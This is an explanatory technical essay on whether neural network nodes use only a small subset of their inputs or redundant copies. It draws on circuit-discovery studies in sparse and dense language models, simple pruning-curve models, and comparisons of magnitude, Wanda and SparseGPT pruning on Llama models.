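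The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early node responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first node's output to find the opening mark. It then copies the second node's output to the end of the string, where that output determines which mark comes next. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

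With the total number of weights held constant, models with fewer non-zero weights were worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. If the missing weights would have done nothing in a dense network, removing them should not have made the models worse. But allowing only one weight in 1,000 to be non-zero is a far stricter limit than the subset reading requires, and part of the extra computation is needed because chips multiply dense matrices more efficiently and because sparse training leaves many nodes permanently inactive.

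These models cannot show how ordinary networks work, because the training method discouraged spreading a concept over many nodes. The dense models in the same experiment needed circuits 16 times as large. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's values, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark after a double one. The dense model therefore has a direction for this feature, but that direction may involve any number of its nodes.

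The search for small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models and mostly confirmed that sparse ones have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a made-up nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Choosing correctly between "he" and "she" took about ten nodes. No model had learned the nonsense task, so the search must have built this circuit from parts that served other purposes.

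Drori also found that redundancy can be missed when circuits are small. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the evidence for the right word, for a total of 10. A circuit that keeps only five of them supplies 0.5. But transformers include normalization steps, which divide a layer's values by their overall size. If freezing the other nodes also shrinks that size by a factor of 20, normalization restores the evidence to its original strength. The search then finds a circuit with only five of the 100 nodes that the intact network used. When Drori held the normalization at its original scale, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy.

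### Small circuits in ordinary networks

Better evidence for the subset reading would be small circuits in a network that nobody had trained to be sparse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model, and reported the results in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The task was to choose the right form of a verb, for instance "do" after "The athletes that the managers like". For each node v they computed

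score(v) = Δv × ∂m/∂v

where Δv is the node's output for the original text minus its output for a version with the subject's number switched (here, "The athlete that the managers like"), and m is the model's preference for the original text's correct verb form over the other. They computed the derivative in a version of the network with its nonlinear steps replaced by linear approximations. Then they kept the highest-scoring nodes, set the others to their average values and measured

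faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

If the preference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every node averaged out, and 4.2 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 0.8. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 nodes of this kind were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1. Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes by a formula instead of searching for a combination that gave the right answers, so they had less opportunity to assemble a circuit from unrelated parts.

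The connections between nodes are more direct evidence of how many inputs each node uses. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring nodes and found that the top 10%, about 100,000 connections, gave a faithfulness above 0.8. The circuit is therefore sparse but not tiny, with about 100 connections per node.

A node in Llama reads 4,096 channels, and earlier nodes can write to all of them, so a connection from one node to another is an effective weight that combines up to 4,096 products, much like the effective weights between features in superposition. A node that responds to only 100 earlier nodes may still need most of its incoming weights to distinguish their signals from everything else on the same channels.

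The other difficulty is that a circuit for choosing verb forms reveals little about what the remaining nodes do on other tasks. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component can have different functions on different kinds of input, and therefore examines single weights over the whole training distribution. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes from a vision transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes, while limiting the normalization effect that Drori had found. On average a circuit contained 15.0% of the model's 74,160 nodes, but only 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90 of the circuits. Eight circuits that shared only this common core would be enough to include every node. The actual circuits overlap more, especially for related classes, but a node unused for one class is often used for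 another.

Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain the weights each class depends on. After pruning 70% of the weights without retraining, Zhang restored some of them for one class at a time. Restoring weights between nodes in the class's own circuit undid most of the damage, summed over classes, and far more than restoring an equal number of weights elsewhere. Each class thus depends on a limited set of connections, as the subset reading predicts. But the circuits kept about as many nodes as in the dense model, connected by fewer weights. After 70% or 90% pruning by a score that combines a weight's magnitude with its input's activity, followed by retraining, they contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more of the nodes than before.

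Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing tasks at all. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they ran ten million pieces of text through Llama 3.1 8B, recorded the five most influential nodes in each layer and grouped nodes that were repeatedly influential together. They tested these communities on ten million further texts. To measure the damage from removing nodes, they compared the model's probabilities for the next word before (p) and after (q):

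D = Σ p ln(p/q)

D is zero if nothing changes. A community counted as explaining a layer's contribution to a prediction if removing the community and removing the whole layer each gave a D of at least 0.7, and removing everything in the layer except the community gave a D of at most 0.2. A few nodes that are influential on a large share of all texts were never removed. On 10.3% of the texts, a community of at most 128 nodes met these criteria for at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. On 3.3% of the texts, a single community explained at least 12 layers.

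The remaining 89.7% may depend on larger groups of nodes, or the method may have missed the small ones. It covered only the last position in each text, and each run of the grouping procedure could assign a node to only one community. Shilov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reserve small groups for frequent computations that need exact answers, such as grammatical agreement, because this protects those computations from interference.

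One community of six nodes makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The six layers that contain these nodes have 86,016 nodes in total. On 8,000 texts ending in "an", removing the six nodes gave a median D of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the always-influential nodes, and removing every other node in those layers, gave a median D of 0.053.

Shilov and colleagues then removed every possible combination of the community's six nodes, on 100 of these texts and with the other nodes in the six layers still absent. Removing any one node left the average D between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six present. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third node as well raised it to 2.20. One well-chosen pair was enough to keep D at 0.07. Measured by effect on the prediction, about six of the 86,016 nodes carry this behavior and as few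 as two are enough, which fits both the subset reading and the redundancy reading. The amount of redundancy varies between behaviors. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single node raised D from 0.05 to 7.37.

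## The pruning curve each reading predicts

Shilov and colleagues could measure redundancy directly because six nodes allow only 64 combinations of removals. Two hundred carriers would allow more than 10⁶⁰, so experimenters usually rely on a pruning curve instead. A simplified model of a single node, meant only as an illustration, shows what such a curve reveals about n, k and t.

### One node with equal carriers

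As before, a node has n inputs. Of these, k carry some feature, and the node needs t of those carriers. Suppose the carriers all count equally and the other n − k inputs have no effect.

Ideal selected pruning removes the n − k irrelevant weights first and then the k − t spare carriers. The node fails when fewer than t weights are left, so the kept fraction at failure is t/n.

Random pruning keeps each weight with some probability q, whether or not it belongs to a carrier. On average qk carriers survive, so the node fails when q falls to about t/k. The number of survivors has a standard deviation of √(kq(1 − q)). This is small compared with k if k is large, and the failure is then sharp. Dividing one kept fraction by the other gives

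(t/n) / (t/k) = k/n

which is the fraction of its inputs that the node uses for the feature.

Take a node with 1,000 inputs that needs 50 carriers:

| Carriers (k) | Ideal selected pruning fails at | Random pruning fails near | k/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% removed | 1–2% removed | 0.05 |
| 200 | 95% removed | 75% removed | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 95% removed | 95% removed | 1 |

With 50 carriers, the node needs all of them. If random pruning removes 5% of the weights, the chance that every carrier survives is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 200 carriers, the node still works about 95% of the time when 70% of the weights are gone, but only about 5% of the time when 80% are gone. With 1,000 carriers, every input is a carrier, so it doesn't matter which ones the experimenter removes.

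Ideal selected pruning fails at the same point in all three cases. An experimenter who has only that curve can't distinguish a node with no spare carriers from one with 20 times as many as it needs.

The random curve has the opposite limitation, because it gives t/k but not k/n. Under random pruning, a node with 20 carriers that needs 5, one with 200 that needs 50 and one with 1,000 that needs 250 all fail when about 75% of inputs are removed. Selected pruning distinguishes them, because they fail at 99.5%, 95% and 75% removed, respectively.

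An experimenter can work out t and k from the two curves. Suppose a node with 1,000 inputs fails under selected pruning when 2% of the weights are left, and under random pruning when 40% are left. Then t is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, and k is 20/0.4 = 50. The node uses only 5% of its inputs for the feature, as the subset reading predicts, and has 2.5 times as many carriers as it needs, as the redundancy reading predicts.

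The extreme version of each reading is therefore testable. If nodes have no spare carriers, even light random pruning should do damage. A node that needs all of its 20 carriers has about a one-in-a-million chance of keeping them all when half its weights are removed at random. If every input is a carrier, selected pruning should work no better than random pruning.

The calculation assumes that the pruning score ranks every irrelevant weight below every carrier. A less accurate score makes selected pruning fail earlier, so k/n looks larger than it is. With a useless score, the two curves coincide, and the node appears to use all its inputs even if it uses only 20.

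### A node that averages its carriers

Many nodes respond by degrees. Suppose each of the k carriers outputs 1 when the feature is present, and the node averages them. After random pruning, the experimenter multiplies the surviving weights by 1/q so that the output is still 1 on average. The number of survivors has a mean of qk and a standard deviation of √(kq(1 − q)), so the output fluctuates from one random pruning to another by

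√(kq(1 − q)) / (qk) = √((1 − q) / (qk))

relative to its mean. For 4 and 100 carriers this gives:

| Weights kept (q) | Fluctuation with k = 4 | Fluctuation with k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 150% | 30% |

The output gets less accurate gradually, so the point at which the node fails depends on how much error the rest of the network tolerates. If it tolerates fluctuations of up to 20%, random pruning can remove 80% of the weights when there are 100 carriers, but only about 14% when there are four. The total number of inputs, n, does not appear in the formula.

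Without rescaling, the average output shrinks to q. Suppose a later node responds only if it receives at least 0.6. With 100 carriers and half the weights gone, the output is about 0.5, give or take 0.05, so the later node almost never responds. With four carriers, it responds whenever three or four survive, which happens 31% of the time. Extra carriers make failure more likely here because at least 60% of them must survive, so the needed number t grows with k. Multiplying the surviving weights by a single constant removes the problem.

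*The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar contrast to mark the best and worst cases of tolerance to random faults. Each input fails with a small probability p, and there is no rescaling. A node that averages n inputs of 1 and a node that copies a single input both lose a fraction p of their output on average. The variance of that loss is about p/n for the averaging node and about p for the copying node, however many unused inputs the copying node has. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.1%, the averaging node nearly always loses between zero and 0.4% of its output, while the copying node loses everything one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise.

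They also proved that in a deep network the variance of the error falls as 1/n if neighboring nodes in a layer compute similar functions. This amounts to assuming redundancy, since each node then has near-copies. The proof also assumes that failures are rare, with p around 0.01% to 0.1%, and that the network is smooth, but a ReLU is not smooth at zero. It therefore does not cover removing half the weights from a typical ReLU network.

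### Carriers of unequal strength

Real carriers differ in strength. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, proved that the fluctuation formula still holds for a sum of unequal contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, none of them negative, if an effective count replaces k:

K = (Σcᵢ)² / Σcᵢ²

Litwin-Kumar and colleagues used this formula for dimension, with eigenvalues where we have contributions. If k carriers contribute equally, K = k. Suppose instead that ten carriers contribute 1 each and 90 contribute 0.1 each. The contributions add up to 19 and their squares to 10.9, so K = 19²/10.9, or about 33. After half the weights are removed, the output fluctuates by 17%, compared with the 10% expected from 100 equal carriers.

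When carriers are unequal, the number a node needs depends on which ones remain. Suppose the node in this example must receive at least half of its original total, or 9.5. The ten strong carriers are enough by themselves, but the 90 weak ones supply only 9. If the node has 1,000 inputs, ideal selected pruning can leave as few as 10 weights, or 1%, while random pruning fails when about 50% are left. Dividing 1% by 50% gives an estimated k/n of 0.02, or 20 carriers, although the node has 100. Uneven strengths therefore make a node seem to use fewer inputs than it does.

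Spreading a feature more evenly across the same number of carriers should make a network more tolerant of random deletion but less tolerant of deletion that starts with the weakest nodes. Sager and colleagues found both effects in trained networks.

A large gap between the curves can appear even in the extreme case where the node uses every input. Koyuncu (2026), in *Theoretical Guarantees for One-Shot Magnitude Pruning and Compute-Adaptive Early Exit*, considered a node with many normally distributed weights and removed the smallest. One measure of the damage is the cosine of the angle between the original and pruned lists of weights. If the inputs vary independently and equally around zero, this cosine is also the correlation between the node's sums before and after pruning. Its square is the share of the total squared weight that remains. Under random pruning that share is q, so the cosine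 is √q.

| Weights kept | Smallest removed first | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Removing the smallest 40% of the weights rotates the weight vector by only about 11 degrees, and the weighted sum changes sign for about 6% of inputs. The decline is smooth because the weights range continuously from small to large.

Suppose the network can tolerate a correlation as low as 0.66. Magnitude pruning reaches this level with 10% of the weights left, and random pruning with 44% left. The ratio of these fractions suggests that the node uses 23% of its inputs, although all of its weights contribute. If the network needs a correlation of 0.98, the fractions are 60% and 96%, and the ratio rises to 62%. A gap between the two curves is therefore weaker evidence for the subset reading than the model with equal carriers suggests, and the size of the gap depends on the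 chosen level of performance.

Selection can also help by finding nodes whose errors cancel. Averaging m randomly chosen nodes typically gives a squared error that falls as 1/m. *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/m² if each node added is the one that lowers the loss most. The result also covers large, untrained networks with random weights, so selection can have this advantage even if training has not concentrated features on a few nodes.

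### Many nodes and several layers

A smooth pruning curve for a whole network does not show that its nodes respond gradually, because the curve combines many features and nodes, each of which can have its own k and t. If the ratio t/k varies evenly from 10% to 90% across the features a network needs, random pruning eliminates those features gradually, and accuracy may decline gently even if every node fails abruptly.

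Mixing nodes that have different numbers of carriers can also make the ratio of the two failure points meaningless. Suppose every node has 1,000 inputs. In half the nodes, all the inputs are carriers and the node needs 400 of them. The other nodes have 20 carriers and need 18. The network works only if both groups do, and the experimenter removes the same fraction of weights from every node. Random pruning fails with about 90% of the weights left, because the nodes with 20 carriers stop working. Ideal selected pruning fails with 40% left, because the nodes with 1,000 carriers stop working. The ratio is 0.44, which would imply about 440 carriers per node, but the nodes actually have either 1,000 or 20.

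Depth matters because each node that fails leaves the next layer with one fewer node carrying the feature. Suppose a feature passes through several layers, with 200 nodes carrying it in each, and every node needs at least 50 working inputs from the layer before. If random pruning removes 65% of the weights, each node keeps about 70 of those inputs, and about 99.9% of the nodes work in every layer. The network repairs the losses at each layer, as Marshall and Kirchner's argument about dropout requires. At 70% pruning, about 95% of the nodes work in the first layer, 88% in the second, 70% in the third, 9% in the fourth and none in the fifth. A single layer would have survived until about 75%, so depth makes the failure earlier and more abrupt.

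When nodes respond by degrees, the damage from depth depends on their nonlinearity. Koyuncu extended the analysis of magnitude pruning to very wide networks with independent random weights, and rescaled the surviving weights so that the signal did not shrink. Let s be the cosine for a single node, which is 0.982 when 40% of the weights are gone, and let aᵢ be the similarity between the original and pruned networks after layer i, starting from a₀ = 1. If nodes output only the sign of their sum, +1 or −1, then

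aᵢ = (2/π) arcsin(s·aᵢ₋₁)

With ReLUs, the rule is

aᵢ = [√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)] / π, where r = s·aᵢ₋₁

After five layers, the similarity is 0.93 for ReLUs but 0.19 for sign nodes. After ten, it is 0.90 and 0.02. A small error that pushes a node's sum across zero reverses a sign node's output but changes a ReLU's output only slightly.

Koyuncu also pruned trained image classifiers, without rescaling, and found the same order. A network of sign nodes lost accuracy rapidly after mild pruning, while a seven-layer ReLU network stayed accurate through moderate pruning. MobileNetV2, which is deeper and also caps its nodes' outputs, failed with less pruning than the seven-layer network. Differences between two architectures' pruning curves may therefore have nothing to do with how many inputs carry each feature.

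### Proved limits for random and magnitude pruning

The failure points above come from simplified models. Qian and Klabjan (2021), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning*, proved how much pruning is safe in networks whose weights are independent of one another. They left the first and last layers intact and did not retrain. The pruned network's output had to stay within a distance ε of the original for every input of length 1 or less. With high probability, this holds if the network is wide enough and the experimenter removes about

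D^(1 − α)

of the D weights in each remaining layer, where α is a number between 0 and 1. This is a fraction D^(−α) of the layer. With α = 0.25, a layer of 10,000 weights can lose 1,000 of them, or 10%. A layer of 100 million can lose a million, or 1%.

The theorems require layer widths that grow as (C/ε)^(1/α) for magnitude pruning and (C/ε)^(4/α) for random pruning, with a different constant C in each. If C/ε were 10 in both cases and α were 0.25, magnitude pruning would need layers of 10,000 nodes and random pruning would need 10¹⁶. Some of this difference may come from the proofs, because the theorem on magnitude pruning assumes uniformly distributed weights, while the one on random pruning allows a wider range of distributions.

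For a fixed α, wider layers can lose a smaller fraction of their weights, but the bound on the error also gets tighter. It is more informative to hold the error fixed and ask for the largest fraction that the theorems allow. In a network whose layers all have d nodes, D = d², and the fraction is d^(−2α). Combining this with the required widths gives at most

(ε/C)² for magnitude pruning and (ε/C)⁸ for random pruning

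The width cancels out, so adding nodes does not increase the fraction that the theorems guarantee to be safe. In the model with equal carriers, by contrast, the fraction of its weights that a node can lose grows as the node gains carriers, provided t stays fixed.

The theorems give no such benefit because they do not assume any redundancy. If weights are independent and average zero, randomly removing half of them removes about half the variance of a node's sum. The typical error is then √0.5, or 71%, of the sum's typical size, whether the node has 100 inputs or a million. Each input contributes something the others do not, whereas in a node that averages copies of one signal, the sum of the surviving copies still represents that signal.

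The proofs also use a worst-case bound on how error grows with depth. They assume that each layer doubles the error from the previous layer and adds an error of its own, s. The bound is 0 after the first layer, which is left intact, then s, 3s, 7s and so on. With l layers of weights, the last also intact, it reaches (2^(l − 2) − 1)s. The factor multiplying s, which is part of C, is 7 for five layers and 255 for ten. Even if every other constant were 1 and the allowed error were as large as 1, the guaranteed fraction for five layers would be about 2% for magnitude pruning and less than one in five million for random pruning.

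These are lower limits on how much pruning is safe, so pruning beyond them need not cause failure. Qian and Klabjan's results match the simple model's prediction that selected pruning is safer than random pruning. But the results can't show which reading is right, because Qian and Klabjan assume independent weights, which rules out the duplication that the redundancy reading proposes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, looked for the point where pruning must fail, the counterpart of t/n for a whole network. They treated the network's D weights as a point in a D-dimensional space and asked how far it can move in each direction before the loss rises by more than a chosen amount. Let rᵢ be that distance in direction i, and let R be the length of the list of removed weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The smallest fraction that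 the experimenter must keep is then about

1 − (1/D) Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

A flat direction, in which rᵢ is much larger than R, contributes almost 1 to the sum, and a steep one contributes almost 0. Suppose R is 1, and rᵢ is 10 in 90% of the directions and 0.1 in the others. The sum divided by D is about 0.89, so the network must keep about 11% of its weights. Removing small weights keeps R low, which is a reason to prune by magnitude. Zhang and colleagues report that the predicted thresholds closely match their experiments.

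Flat directions, however, are compatible with both readings. Suppose a node has ten inputs that always agree, and it responds correctly if their weights add up to 1. Raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount doesn't change the node's output, so nine of the ten directions are flat. Nine directions are also flat if the node uses only the first input and the other nine are always zero.

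## Comparing random and selected pruning on the same network

*Train first VS prune first in neural networks* (Donald Hobson, 2022) uses pictures to show the difference between random and selected pruning in a very small network. The network has two hidden layers of 50 nodes and classifies points arranged in spirals. Whenever Hobson removed a node, he adjusted the next layer's biases to compensate for its average output.

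When Hobson removed a random half of the nodes from both layers, the network often misclassified a large part of the plane. When Hobson instead removed the nodes whose outputs varied least across the training data, the map of the network's answers looked the same as before. Training had left some weights between the two layers at exactly their initial random values, as the subset reading predicts.

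A smaller network, with a single hidden layer of 20 ReLUs, was trained to classify points as inside or outside a circle. With all its nodes, it had a loss of 0.117. When each node had a 75% chance of being kept, the average loss was 0.58. It rose to 0.88 at 50% and 1.03 at 25%. Always predicting a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, so removing about half the nodes at random was worse, on average, than making that constant prediction. But removing only one particular node raised the loss to just 0.119.

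Four of the 20 nodes push the output toward "inside" by a constant amount, and each of the others rules out points that lie too far in some direction. A random subset may have no node that rules out points beyond one side of the circle. It may also lose the constant push, because nothing corrected the biases in this network.

### One computation on few nodes or many

Sager and colleagues trained networks to do the same task by the same method, but varied how many nodes took part. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 30 and give the remainder after division by 31, so 20 + 15 gives 4. The network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs and trained on 60% of the 961 possible pairs. It got all the training pairs right after about 100 passes through the data, but needed more than 1,200 to reach 95% accuracy on the other pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

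The trained network turns each number a into an angle. The simplest version maps a to 360° × a/31, so 20 becomes 232.3° and 15 becomes 174.2°. They add up to 406.5°, which is the same direction as 46.5°, the angle for 4. The network also uses higher frequencies, where the angle goes around the circle several times as a runs from 0 to 30. Many first-layer nodes can carry the same frequency, and training affects how many do.

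To count the nodes in use, Sager and colleagues computed the effective count K from the length of each node's outgoing weight vector. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective nodes out of 256. About 84 nodes were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. The outgoing weights were still spread almost evenly over the layer when the network first got every training pair right. They became concentrated in fewer nodes after that but before accuracy on new pairs rose, so the nearly unused nodes were not left over from initialization.

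The concentration comes from how Sager and colleagues combined weight decay, a steady pull toward zero, with the training method Adam. Adam divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient, the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, so even a weight with a tiny gradient takes normal-sized steps. They added the weight decay to the gradient before this scaling. If the gradients for a node's incoming weights are small compared with the decay, normal-sized steps mostly shrink those weights.

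To keep all the nodes in use, they rescaled the gradients before passing them to Adam:

new gradient of node j = gⱼ × (average length of all gradients) / (length of gⱼ)

Three nodes with gradients of length 1, 2 and 9 would all have their gradients rescaled to length 4, with directions unchanged. Equalizing the lengths raised the effective count to 254 and left no node nearly unused. Training loss stayed within a few percent of its previous value, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Adjusting each node's weight decay instead of its gradient spread the network just as widely, which supports the explanation.

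Outgoing weights can be a misleading measure, because doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Sager and colleagues therefore also deleted each node in turn and recorded how much the score of the right answer changed. By this measure, the effective count rose from about 108 to 205. The distributed network also relied on somewhat more frequencies than the concentrated one, so distribution is not the only difference between them.

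### Deleting nodes in different orders

Sager and colleagues then deleted first-layer nodes, each of which is one of the 256 inputs to every second-layer node, without retraining. The table gives the average test accuracy as the deleted fraction goes from 0 to 80%, for five networks of each kind:

| Order of deletion | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.675 | 0.776 |
| Smallest outgoing weights first | 0.949 | 0.718 |
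| Largest outgoing weights first | 0.340 | 0.585 |

The distributed network tolerates random deletion better, but the concentrated network does better when the smallest nodes are deleted first. In that case, the concentrated network stays above 90% accuracy until 62% of its nodes are gone, compared with 20% for the distributed network. This is partly because the distributed network's accuracy starts closer to 90%.

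The gap between the two curves also matches the prediction of the model with n, k and t. In the concentrated network, deleting the smallest nodes first does far less damage than deleting nodes at random, because many inputs are barely used. In the distributed network, where nearly every node is in use, deleting the smallest first does slightly more damage than random deletion.

The advantage under random deletion is modest, and the fluctuation formula helps explain why. When half the nodes are deleted, an output that averages 154 effective contributions fluctuates by 8.1%, and one that averages 254 fluctuates by 6.3%. Using the counts from single deletions, 108 and 205, gives fluctuations of 9.6% and 7.0%.

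But the distributed network does not need all the nodes it uses. Sager and colleagues also tried greedy pruning, a slower procedure that removes whichever node raises the training loss least, recalculates, and repeats. The distributed network could lose 160 of its 256 nodes this way and stay above 90% accuracy, compared with 191 for the concentrated one. The distributed network's outgoing weights are so similar in size that they are a poor guide to which nodes can be removed, so comparing only random and smallest-first deletion would wrongly suggest that selection cannot help.

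The differences are larger in a layer of 2,048 nodes, where both kinds of network start at 99.8% accuracy:

| | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Effective nodes | 332 | 2,046 |
| Nodes left at 95% accuracy, greedy pruning | 73 | 171 |
| Nodes left at 95% accuracy, smallest first | 143 | 1,692 |

The concentrated network fits the subset reading because it uses about a sixth of the layer, and it fits the redundancy reading because it uses about four and a half times as many nodes as greedy pruning leaves. The distributed network uses essentially all its nodes, 12 times the 171 that greedy pruning leaves. However, greedy pruning can select nodes whose errors cancel, so 171 nodes chosen at random would probably not be enough.

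The number of nodes needed also depends on training. When Sager and colleagues gave each node an adjustable multiplier subject to weight decay, greedy pruning left only 18 of 2,048 nodes on average. A small pruned network therefore does not show how many nodes the task requires.

Other ways of spreading the computation had similar effects. Rescaling the outgoing weights without changing the gradients made the network as tolerant of random deletion as equalizing the gradients did. Training with 10% dropout raised the effective count to 95% of the layer and the average accuracy under random deletion to 0.79. With 50% dropout, they rose to 99% and 0.82. Dropout made this network more redundant, which it did not do in Nanda and colleagues' experiments with ResNet50.

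Effective counts are less useful for comparing networks trained on different tasks. Sager and colleagues also trained networks to decide whether the number of ones among three specific bits was odd or even, while ignoring 17 other bits. The ordinary version used only 15% of its layer but averaged 0.865 under random deletion, better than the distributed addition network. It has fewer carriers than the addition network but presumably needs a smaller share of them.

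### How Wanda and SparseGPT choose weights

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers look for ways to prune one without retraining it. Magnitude pruning often does badly, and *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the inputs. In models above roughly six billion parameters, a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest. Suppose a node has a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 1 and a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 100. The first contributes 0.5 and the second contributes 10, but magnitude pruning removes the second because its weight is smaller.

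Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to node i by

score = |wᵢⱼ| × ‖xⱼ‖

where ‖xⱼ‖ measures the typical size of input j over 128 sample texts. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights of each node, the same fraction for every node, and leaves the others unchanged. Pruning 50% with Wanda therefore disconnects half of every node's inputs, which makes it a fairly direct test of how many of the n inputs matter.

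The usual measure of damage is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain about the next word or word fragment, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and to 17.29 with magnitude pruning. When they instead ranked each weight's magnitude only against others from the same input, so that the size of the input no longer affected the ranking, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of 8.86. Much of the harm from magnitude pruning thus came from choosing the wrong weights to remove, not from a shortage of dispensable ones.

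Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, had already introduced a method that also takes account of how inputs vary together. Let H be the table of products of the inputs, summed over the sample texts. The smallest possible error from removing weight m, once the remaining weights have adjusted, is

error = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. For two inputs with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, removing the first weight costs w₁²(1 − ρ²), and the method adds ρw₁ to the second weight. If w₁ = 1 and the inputs are unrelated, the cost is 1. If their correlation is 0.9, the cost is only 0.19 and the second weight rises by 0.9. If the inputs are identical, the cost is zero and the adjustment is the same as Srinivas and Babu's "surgery". To save time, SparseGPT works through the inputs in order and adjusts only the weights it has not yet reached.

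Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, put the three methods in a common form. If pruning changes a node's weight on input j by Δⱼ, each method tries to keep a different quantity small:

- Magnitude pruning: the sum of Δⱼ²
- Wanda: the sum of Δⱼ² times the average of xⱼ²
- SparseGPT: the average of (Δ₁x₁ + Δ₂x₂ + …)², which is the actual squared error in the node's sum

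Magnitude pruning measures the error from removing a weight correctly only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, while Wanda requires only that they be uncorrelated. Both Wanda and SparseGPT can find inputs that contribute little. SparseGPT can also remove an input that largely duplicates others, because it adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

### Pruning curves for language models

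*The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) compares the methods on Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues measured perplexities of 5.12 and 3.12 for the unpruned models.

| Weights removed | Magnitude, 7B | Wanda, 7B | SparseGPT, 7B | Magnitude, 70B | Wanda, 70B | SparseGPT, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.9 | 6.31 | 6.09 | 4.99 | 3.91 | 3.81 |
| 60% | 3,700 | 9.21 | 7.86 | 8.20 | 4.80 | 4.52 |
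| 65% | 37,000 | 18.7 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 5.88 | 5.22 |
| 70% | 52,000 | 60.1 | 15.9 | 1,500 | 8.75 | 6.72 |
| 75% | 48,000 | 288 | 26.7 | 25,000 | 18.0 | 9.48 |

The effective density is the fraction of weights left when selected pruning first causes a stated loss of performance. If that loss is a doubling of perplexity, the effective density with either Wanda or SparseGPT is between 35% and 40% for the smaller model and between 30% and 35% for the larger one. With magnitude pruning, it is above 50% for the smaller model and between 40% and 45% for the larger one. The Wanda and SparseGPT results suggest that nodes can function with roughly a third of their inputs. This is an upper estimate, since a better method of scoring weights might allow more of them to be removed.

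Adjusting the surviving weights makes a large difference only after heavy pruning. When Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA 7B's weights with Wanda, adjusting the rest changed perplexity only from 7.26 to 7.32. With 70% removed, the same kind of adjustment lowered it from 84.5 to 29.65. This suggests that the first half of the weights contributed little that the others needed to replace. Further pruning removes weights that matter, but other inputs carry enough of the same information to partly compensate.

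Perplexity can make a damaged model look better than it is. *The Sparsity Whisperer* reports a perplexity of 60.1 for the 7B model pruned with Wanda to 70% sparsity, but *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives that model's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests as 34.3%, slightly below the 36% or so expected from guessing. The unpruned model gets 59.7%, the SparseGPT version 42.1% and a modified form of magnitude pruning 52.2%. The network can therefore perform much better at this sparsity than Wanda's curve implies.

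Pruning gradually and adapting the remaining weights preserves more of a model's performance at high sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), the 7B model has a perplexity of 21.0 after 90% of its weights are removed, compared with 1,369 for SparseGPT and 6,477 for Wanda. But the remaining weights are refitted so much that we can learn little about the original network from this result.

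The gap between methods varies greatly between models. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) covers nine Llama and Qwen models with half their weights removed. Perplexity ranged from 4.98 to 734 after magnitude pruning but only from 3.98 to 10.6 after Wanda. The model that scored 734 scored 5.22 after Wanda. Frantar and Alistarh found a similar contrast in an older model, OPT-175B, which tolerated the removal of about 10% of its weights by magnitude and 60% by SparseGPT.

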